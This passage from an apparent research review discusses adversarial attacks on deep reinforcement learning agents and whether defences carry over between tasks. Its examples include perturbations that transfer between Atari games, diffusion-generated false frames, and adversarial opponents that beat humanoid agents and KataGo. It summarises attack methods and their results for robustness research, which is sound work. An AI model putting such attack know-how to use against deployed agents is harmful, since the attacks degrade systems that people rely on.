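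In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2020), the attacker cannot play the game and therefore cannot train a substitute agent. It can only watch the target play and train one of three other networks on what it sees:

- an "imitator", which predicts the target's next action;
- an "assessor", which predicts how much reward will follow from a frame;
- a "psychic", which predicts the next frame.

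The attacker computes perturbations on one of these networks and adds them to the observations of the target, a DQN or PPO agent playing Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders or Seaquest. Small random noise alone hurt ordinary agents, so Inkawhich and colleagues used targets trained with noise. In all four games, the imitator's perturbations did about as much damage as those from a full substitute agent. The assessor's perturbations generally needed a larger ε to have a similar effect. The psychic's were usually weaker, except on Breakout, where they roughly matched the imitator's.

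The psychic was trained without actions or rewards and outputs a predicted frame, so it makes no decisions that could resemble the agent's. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the attack works because both networks rely on the same parts of the input. In Pong, predicting the next frame and winning both require tracking the ball and paddles. The experiment is good evidence of a common cause within one game, but it provides little evidence about other games because every network was trained on frames from the target's own game.

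Some of the weakness also seems to be specific to individual networks. A multi-step attack, which fits the perturbation more closely to the network used to create it, was less effective than the one-step version.

### Perturbations that carry over between games

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested transfer between games directly.

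1. Take one frame from one game and find a very small perturbation that changes that agent's action.
2. Scale the perturbation to a fixed total length.
3. Add it, unchanged, to every frame that an agent sees in a different game.
4. Compare the damage with that from random noise of the same length.

Korkmaz measures the damage as

impact = (normal score − score under attack) / (normal score − worst score)

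where the worst score comes from always taking the worst action. An impact of 0 means no harm, and 1 means the agent did as badly as possible. Korkmaz computed the perturbations in two ways. The Carlini–Wagner method looks for the shortest one that works, and the elastic-net method also favours changing fewer pixels.

| Game under attack | Random noise | Carlini–Wagner, same game | Carlini–Wagner, other game | Elastic-net, same game | Elastic-net, other game |
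|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

The high numbers are unlikely to be due to chance. In an image with 28,224 values, two random directions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/√28,224, or 0.006. A perturbation from another game should therefore do no more harm than noise unless the two agents have something in common.

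How much agents trained on different games share weaknesses depends on the perturbation method. With elastic-net perturbations, agents for all six games look vulnerable to perturbations from the other games. With Carlini–Wagner perturbations, the BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot agents suffered no more than they did from noise. The noise comparison also favours the elastic-net method, because noise is spread over the whole picture while an elastic-net perturbation is concentrated in a few pixels. Large changes to a few pixels might disturb an agent even if they were chosen at random, so random changes of this kind, with the same length as the perturbation, would have been a better control.

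Part of the damage may come from repeating one perturbation throughout the game. In JamesBond, computing a new elastic-net perturbation for every frame had an impact of 0.10, while repeating a single one had an impact of 0.61. The repeated perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the actions that changed became the same action. Korkmaz takes this as a sign that the perturbation imitates a feature the network uses to choose that action. These results also mean that a perturbation from another game can do great harm just by steadily biasing an agent towards one action. Pong is probably very sensitive to this, since a paddle that drifts to one end of the screen misses most balls.

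Korkmaz concludes that the games themselves contain shared "non-robust features", patterns that help an agent choose actions but that tiny changes can reverse. The experiments do not rule out the simpler explanation that the weakness comes from the network design, since the agents process similar-looking pictures with similar networks. On Pong, perturbations from another game had impacts between 0.97 and 1.00 on four variants of double DQN, a DQN that corrects for overestimated Q-values. But although these variants differ in which memories they train on and how they combine their final outputs, they all use the same design for the layers that first process the picture.

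### Do defended agents keep the shared weaknesses?

If defensive training removed the shared weaknesses, perturbations from undefended agents should fail against defended ones. Korkmaz tested this on SA-DDQN, the double-DQN version of SA-DQN.

| Defended agent's game | Random noise | From an undefended agent, same game | From an undefended agent, other game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
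| RoadRunner | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| BankHeist | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The defended Pong agent lost completely to a perturbation that the attacker had computed without access to the agent. This does not contradict SA-DQN's certificate, because Korkmaz limits the total length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. Changing every value in a Pong stack by 1/255 gives a length of about 0.66. With the same length, an attacker who changes only 1% of the values can change each by 10/255, far more than SA-DQN trains for.

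Korkmaz's later paper, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), calculates the gradient for every frame in ten games and finds the one direction that best summarises them. SA-DDQN agents still had such a direction, but it was concentrated in different parts of the image than in undefended agents. On RoadRunner and Freeway, the size of the defended agents' gradients also varied much more from frame to frame, so these agents were extremely sensitive at some moments.

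The 2021 paper says that defended and undefended agents share "the exact same" sensitive directions, while the 2024 paper calls the two sets of directions disjoint. Both papers' results can be right because an agent can have many weak directions. A perturbation from an undefended agent may still harm a defended one whose weakest direction is different. The summary direction is also unstable on Pong. When Korkmaz took it from one set of an undefended agent's games and applied it to another set, it captured only 49% as much of the gradient as that set's own best direction, compared with 99% on Freeway. Some of the apparent difference between Pong agents could therefore be variation between the sets of games they played.

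If defensive training moves weaknesses instead of removing them, a defence could succeed on every game and still leave each agent with its own new weaknesses.

### Blur, rotation and brightness

When a camera tilts, loses focus or faces the sun, the changes to the image are not limited to 1/255 per pixel. Even moving a bright ball by one pixel changes the values at its edges by far more than that. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested six simple changes of this kind on defended and undefended agents. On Pong, for example, one change shifted the picture by two pixels in one direction and one in the other, and another rotated it by 3 degrees. The table gives the impact of each change.

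| Change | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL | Pong, undefended | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | BankHeist, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Compression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Perspective | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
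| Shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Nearly every agent collapsed, so the table shows that the defences gave little protection, but not that they made agents less robust. Korkmaz bases that stronger claim on tests that vary the strength of each change. In one, raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 steps made a defended agent collapse but hardly affected an undefended one.

That result is surprising at the low end. Brightening every pixel by 3.1 steps is barely more than an attacker with a budget of 3/255 can do. At that budget, SA-DQN still scored 21 on Pong under PGD in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, though it lost more than half its score on RoadRunner. The harm from brightening probably depends on the game and the training run, so it is too early to conclude that these defences always make an agent more fragile.

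Korkmaz suggests that because adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail to a picture, a defended agent may learn to rely on coarser features, such as overall brightness, and then lose more performance when these change. SA-DDQN's result on BankHeist fits this explanation, since blurring removes fine detail and did not harm the agent's performance. But RADIAL, which trains against the same kind of perturbation, lost almost all of its performance under the same blur.

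Korkmaz describes this as a failure to generalise, but it differs from doing badly on new levels. A new level puts familiar objects in new places, while rotating or brightening the picture changes how everything looks. RADIAL kept nearly all of its score on new levels of FruitBot.

### Realistic pictures of something else

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIFT, an attack that replaces the frame with a convincing picture of a different situation. It uses a diffusion model that has learned what the game looks like. One version, SHIFT-O, stays close to the real course of the game but changes an important detail, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. The other, SHIFT-I, shows the agent imaginary events consistent with the earlier false frames.

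The table gives average scores over ten runs with every frame attacked, first for SHIFT-O and then for SHIFT-I. Doom is a first-person shooter and AirSim is a driving simulator. DP-DQN and DMBP use their own diffusion models to reconstruct the true frame from recent frames.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Doom | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN without an attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 75 | 40.3 |
| DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | −354 / −318 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
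| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | −375 / −337 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 20.2 | −300 / −310 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −21.0 | 10.2 / 15.0 | −335 / −336 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | −116 / −303 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | −185 / −302 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN gave no useful protection on Pong, Doom or AirSim, and on AirSim all three scored lower than the undefended DQN. They seem to have helped on Freeway, but an agent can apparently score over 20 there without using the screen input, so these results do not show that the defended agents could still interpret that input.

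The size of the change does not explain these failures. On Freeway, DP-DQN scored between 28.5 and 30.8 under PGD, MinBest and PA-AD, even at budgets of 15/255, and 27.2 when the picture was rotated by 1 degree. SHIFT-I lowered its score to 10.6. SA-DQN and similar defences train an agent to keep the same action when the picture changes slightly. SHIFT moves the ball or the pedestrian in the picture, so an agent that kept acting as before would be ignoring a meaningful change in its input.

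An agent that sees only the false frame cannot detect that it is false, so more training on single frames would not solve the problem. Earlier frames can help if they contradict the false one. DP-DQN and DMBP did better against SHIFT-O than against SHIFT-I in all four environments, probably because a pedestrian who suddenly vanishes under SHIFT-O contradicts the earlier frames, whereas SHIFT-I's false frames are consistent over time.

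The SHIFT attack needs a new diffusion model for each environment, although the same model works against many agents in that environment. Its success is therefore not evidence that agents trained on different games share a weakness.

### The limit the defences state

One reply to Korkmaz and to Sun, Liu and colleagues is that these defences were never claimed to protect against rotated pictures or imaginary pedestrians. SA-DQN's certificate covers only changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, so results outside that range cannot refute it. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge this limit for RADIAL. They write that their work covers only one kind of robustness, leave contrast and brightness to future research, and warn that terms such as "certified defense" "may sound very convincing to a non-expert".

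This rebuts the claim that the defences fail at their own task, but it is less useful to someone who wants to use them in a car. It also does not address Korkmaz's claim that the defences have drawbacks, because a defence with a valid certificate could still do net harm if it makes an agent worse at handling changes in brightness.

Because of the ε limit, a defence that transfers to another game protects the agent there only against similarly small changes. Even if SA-DQN's protection transferred perfectly to a driving agent, the agent would still be unprotected against glare, which can change the image by more than ε.

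### What shared weaknesses imply for defences

Korkmaz's results are much better evidence that attacks transfer between games than that defences do. Suppose a Pong agent and a RoadRunner agent each have ten weak directions, three of them shared. An attacker can use any of the three against both agents. But if a defence removed all ten from the Pong agent and carried over to the RoadRunner agent, the RoadRunner agent would still have seven, any one of which is enough for an attack. None of the experiments moved a defence from one game to another.

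The evidence better fits the idea that defence methods transfer between games. Agents for many games are vulnerable to small structured changes, so each has weaknesses that a method training against such changes can address. But the method has to find those weaknesses separately for each game, which is consistent with RADIAL's success on four Atari games after separate training on each.

Conditions for transfer are more favourable in robot models, where different tasks can share both weaknesses and protection. *UniTexture* (2026) found that a single altered texture on an object can disrupt one robot model across different instructions and scenes. In Zhang, Yang and colleagues' tests of the transferred defence from the previous section, encoder changes learned on the Object tasks alone raised success on Goal under the old patches to 80.0%, not far below the result with the Spatial changes.

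Yet the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.09, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation, so a weakness that tasks share can have more than one fix. A fix found for one Atari agent may therefore not work for another, even if the same perturbation defeats both, especially since the Atari agents don't share a starting point as the robot models do.

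## Do defences against hostile opponents carry over from Pong to larger games?

Defences against hostile opponents have mostly not carried over from Pong to larger games. A Pong agent becomes harder to beat when it trains against earlier versions of itself, but similar training left simulated humanoids and superhuman Go programs vulnerable to opponents that play badly against almost anyone else. Go programs retrained to resist these opponents learned to beat the ones they had trained against, but then lost to new ones.

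### An opponent as the attack

An attacker who controls the other paddle can change what the agent sees only by where it moves and where it sends the ball. SA-DQN's certificate gives no protection here, because it covers altered images and every image the agent receives is genuine. Researchers call an opponent trained to beat a particular agent this way an adversarial policy.

Finding a hostile opponent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker freezes the agent's weights, treats the agent as part of the environment, and trains a new player that earns reward by beating the agent.

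The ideal measure of an agent's resistance to hostile opponents is its exploitability, which is how much worse it does against its most damaging opponent than perfect play would guarantee. In a symmetric game like Pong, perfect play guarantees at least a draw on average, so exploitability is the average margin by which the best possible opponent wins. *NashPG* (2025), which presents a method for training agents that are hard to exploit, calculates this exactly for small games such as three-card Kuhn poker, but relies on approximations and direct matches for large ones. On Pong, researchers train an opponent and measure its results, which gives only a lower limit on exploitability because a better opponent might win by more.

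### Chainer and Pool

A DQN that trains against Atari's built-in opponent learns that opponent's weaknesses. *Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a DQN that perfected a "kill shot" towards the top or bottom of the court, which the opponent could not return. The researchers wanted agents with more general skills, so they tried two kinds of self-play in a version of Pong where programs can control both paddles.

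Chainer trains each agent against its predecessor.

1. A standard DQN trains for 45 million steps against the built-in opponent.
2. A new agent learns from scratch against a frozen copy of that DQN.
3. Once the agent averages more than 15 points over ten matches, a frozen copy of it becomes the next opponent, and training continues.

Pool saves a copy of the agent every 250,000 steps, keeps the latest five, and picks one at random as the next opponent. In both schemes the agent sometimes changes sides, and mirroring the picture lets one network play on either side.

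He and colleagues measured robustness by training a new opponent against each finished agent and recording the opponent's score after 6 million steps. Opponents trained against the standard DQN reached a perfect score of 21 within about 1 million steps. Agents trained with the Chainer and Pool schemes were harder to beat, and later agents in each scheme held the opponent to lower scores than earlier ones.

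Letting an attacker adapt to the finished agent is a much better test than a match against an old opponent. He et al. also report matches against an old opponent. The seventh Chainer agent beat the standard DQN by 20 points on average, and a Pool agent with 25 million steps of training beat it by 20.4. But the Chainer series began by learning to beat that same DQN, which had only ever played against the game's computer opponent.

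To see whether self-play had taught the networks more about the game, they also used a linear formula to predict where the ball would arrive from the activity in each network's last layer. The typical error was 16.6 pixels for the standard DQN, 14.6 for Pool and 14.2 for Chainer, on a court 82 pixels high. Always guessing the average position would give an error of about 22 pixels. Self-play helped, but by this measure none of the networks tracked the ball very precisely.

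### Self-play agents can still lose at Pong

Results from the same year are less encouraging. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022) tested methods closely related to both schemes. Their "self-play" trains each player in turn to beat the other's latest version, much as Chainer does. Their "fictitious self-play" trains each player against all of the other's past versions, like Pool with an unlimited queue.

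Nash DQN learns a Q-value for every pair of the two players' actions. It then chooses its action from a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. For example, two players might choose high or low at the same moment, with the agent gaining a point only if the choices differ. An agent that always chooses high gets nothing once the opponent notices. An agent that chooses either with equal probability gains half a point on average, whatever the opponent does.

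Each agent trained for 50,000 games of at most 300 steps and took the console's memory as input instead of the screen image. Ding and colleagues then trained a DQN for 10,000 games to exploit each agent. The table gives this exploiter's score against the best agent from each method. A score above zero means the exploiter outscored the agent.

| Game | Self-play | Fictitious self-play | Nash DQN |
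|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 4.84 | 5.34 | −1.72 |
| Boxing | 68.89 | 89.30 | −74.57 |
| Double Dunk (basketball) | 5.75 | 6.03 | −0.25 |
| Tennis | 4.35 | 2.87 | −0.35 |
| Surround | 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.03 |
| Slime Volleyball | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

Agents trained with either kind of self-play lost to the exploiter on Pong. This is consistent with He and colleagues, who showed only that self-play makes an agent harder to beat than a standard DQN. The inputs and game lengths also differed between the studies.

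Nash DQN's good result on Pong carried over to Boxing, Double Dunk and Tennis, but not to Surround. In Boxing, one self-play agent learned to hide in a corner, which works against an opponent that never looks there, but the exploiter learned to find it and then scored heavily. When Ding and colleagues gave the exploiter 50,000 games, as many as the agents had trained for, their agents remained hard to exploit in all five games tested except Double Dunk.

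### Humanoids that lose to an opponent lying down

A similar scheme had already failed on larger tasks years before Chainer and Pool. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) attacked simulated robots that had trained against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, as in Pool, for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

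In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, and an adversarial one won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversarial blocker, but did worse than before against an ordinary one. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. A pixel attack also works through the victim's observations, but here the attacker has to produce the harmful observation by moving its own body.

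The attack worked much less well on four-legged robots in a wrestling game than on humanoids. It takes 15 numbers to describe the joints of a four-legged adversary and 24 to describe those of a humanoid. Gleave and colleagues take the difference in results as evidence that agents with larger observations are easier to attack. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of observation size.

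Retraining the runner against the adversary cut that adversary's win rate to around 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its skill against an ordinary blocker, so Gleave and colleagues also tried retraining against both. This runner lost 57% of its games to the ordinary blocker, about nine points more than before retraining. When they repeated the attack, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They won by lying on the ground where the runner would trip over them, so retraining may have removed the original confusion but left the runner vulnerable to tripping.

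### Training against a population

Retraining might fail because the agent meets too few kinds of opponent. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested this idea in two small games. They trained one agent against n opponents, each starting from different random weights and training for as many steps as the agent. In Laser Tag, two players on a grid try to hit each other with a beam. In Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out by watching.

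An attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat a Laser Tag agent that had trained by self-play for 25 million. When agents trained against a population of opponents instead, attackers generally needed more steps as the population grew from 20 to 80, and the number had almost doubled at 80. This defence added far more training for the defender than for the attacker, since training an agent and 80 opponents takes 81 times as many steps as training the agent alone. With continued training, attackers eventually beat the population-trained agents too.

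In Simple Push, two opponents protected the agent as well as sixteen did. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the game has only a few broad strategies, which a small population can cover. They leave open how many opponents more complex games need, but expect the number to depend more on the variety of strategies than on the size of the observation. If they are right, Pool's five past agents might cover most of the strategies in Pong but very few of those in Go.

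### Three defences for Go programs

Go is a much harder test of a defence than Pong. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the program in most of these experiments, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move, and it is already superhuman at 64 visits.

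*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million, even though amateurs can beat the adversary. In this "cyclic" attack, KataGo forms a ring of stones around a small enemy group while the adversary surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside, as human players easily see, but it misjudges the danger and loses the ring.

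KataGo's large network did not protect it from an adversary with a much smaller one. Assuming two ordinary 3 × 3 convolutions per block, KataGo's network had about 47 million weights and the adversary's had about 1 million.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The attackers could run the defended program's network on any position, including while planning their own moves, but could not see its weights. The table gives the main results, most of them from the paper's full version (2024). The last column compares the attacker's total training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with the defended program's.

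| Defence | Attacker | Visits | Attacker wins | Attacker's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | adapted cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | new cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | new cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
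| Nine rounds | ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | "atari" | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

#### Training on attack positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer introduced the first defence, which started a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the cyclic attack. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games.

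Adapted adversaries still beat the December 2023 network. One of them used a completely different attack, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back. The rule against repeating a board position forbids that recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

KataGo's developer then added positions from these attacks to the training data. By May 2024, the adapted cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0%. But Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned an old cyclic adversary into a new one that won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The fine-tuning took 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics card), less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 used to train KataGo.

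#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training against.

After nine rounds of the defence, KataGo still lost to new adversaries. One of them, the "atari" adversary, had never played the versions from the middle rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made some attacks harder. The defence also made KataGo weaker overall, since the undefended original won 66% of games against the final version when both searched 4,096 visits.

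Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues see some hope in this, because KataGo needs little computation to learn to beat a known adversary, and a faster way of finding attacks would allow many more rounds.

#### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo's developer suggested that because a convolutional network looks for local patterns, it may learn a rule for whether a group is safe that fails on a large ring. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, whose layers can compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

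The transformer was vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and an adapted one won 78% at 65,536 visits. Adapting the adversary took about 409 GPU-days, which looks high relative to the transformer's training because the transformer had trained for only 563. Convolutions are therefore not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never see the positions it misjudges.

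They also mention ResTNet, a 2024 network that combines convolutions with a transformer. It coped better with a set of cyclic positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but was still vulnerable. They also suggest PSRO, which builds up a collection of strategies and trains each new one against a mixture of the others. In Ding and colleagues' Pong test, however, the exploiter beat the PSRO agent by 5.02 points, about as much as it beat the self-play agents.

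### Does vulnerability grow with the game?

There is little direct evidence that larger games make agents more vulnerable, although results from Pong and Go may suggest it. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) compares versions of Leduc, a simplified poker game, in which the agent can face between about 50 and 5,531 different situations. The attacker removes some of the agent's legal actions instead of playing against it.

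Kujur reports that removals chosen by a learned attacker were 2.2 times as damaging as random ones in the smallest version and 4.8 times as damaging in the largest. Most of this increase comes from random removals doing less harm. A DQN averaged −1.17 per hand with random removals in the smallest version and −0.63 in the largest, compared with −2.57 and −3.00 with learned removals. The ratio was already 4.6 in the second-smallest version, which has 389 situations, and barely rose after that. The study therefore gives weak support to the idea that larger games are more vulnerable, and it does not address hostile opponents.

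### Did Pong foretell the result in Go?

He and colleagues' results did not predict that KataGo would be exploitable. Anyone who inferred from Chainer and Pool that self-play makes agents robust would have expected KataGo, which had far more self-play, to be very hard to exploit. Ding and colleagues' results were a better guide because they showed that an opponent could still beat self-play agents on Pong.

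The attacker's share of the training does not explain the difference. Its six million steps are 24% of the longest-trained Pool agent's total, and most of the successful Go attackers used between 5% and 26% of their target's computation. But the Go attackers used their training better, starting against weak versions of the program or versions with little search and moving on to harder ones as they began to win. A Pong opponent that faces a strong finished agent from the start may lose nearly every rally and learn little. Its low score could then reflect poor training rather than a lack of weaknesses in the agent.

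The structure of the games also affects whether a defence carries over. A Pong agent that is occasionally tricked loses only a few points, but a Go adversary can use many moves to prepare one trap, and capturing a single ring of stones can decide the game.

Researchers also held the Go programs to a stricter standard. In the Pong study, they compared how much opponents scored against different agents, which can show an improvement but sets no threshold for success. Losing 56% of its games to an adversary counts as a serious failure for KataGo, even though that is close to an even result, because amateurs can defend against the same attack almost every time. Ding and colleagues did set a threshold for Pong, requiring that the exploiter not beat the agent, and both forms of self-play failed to meet it.
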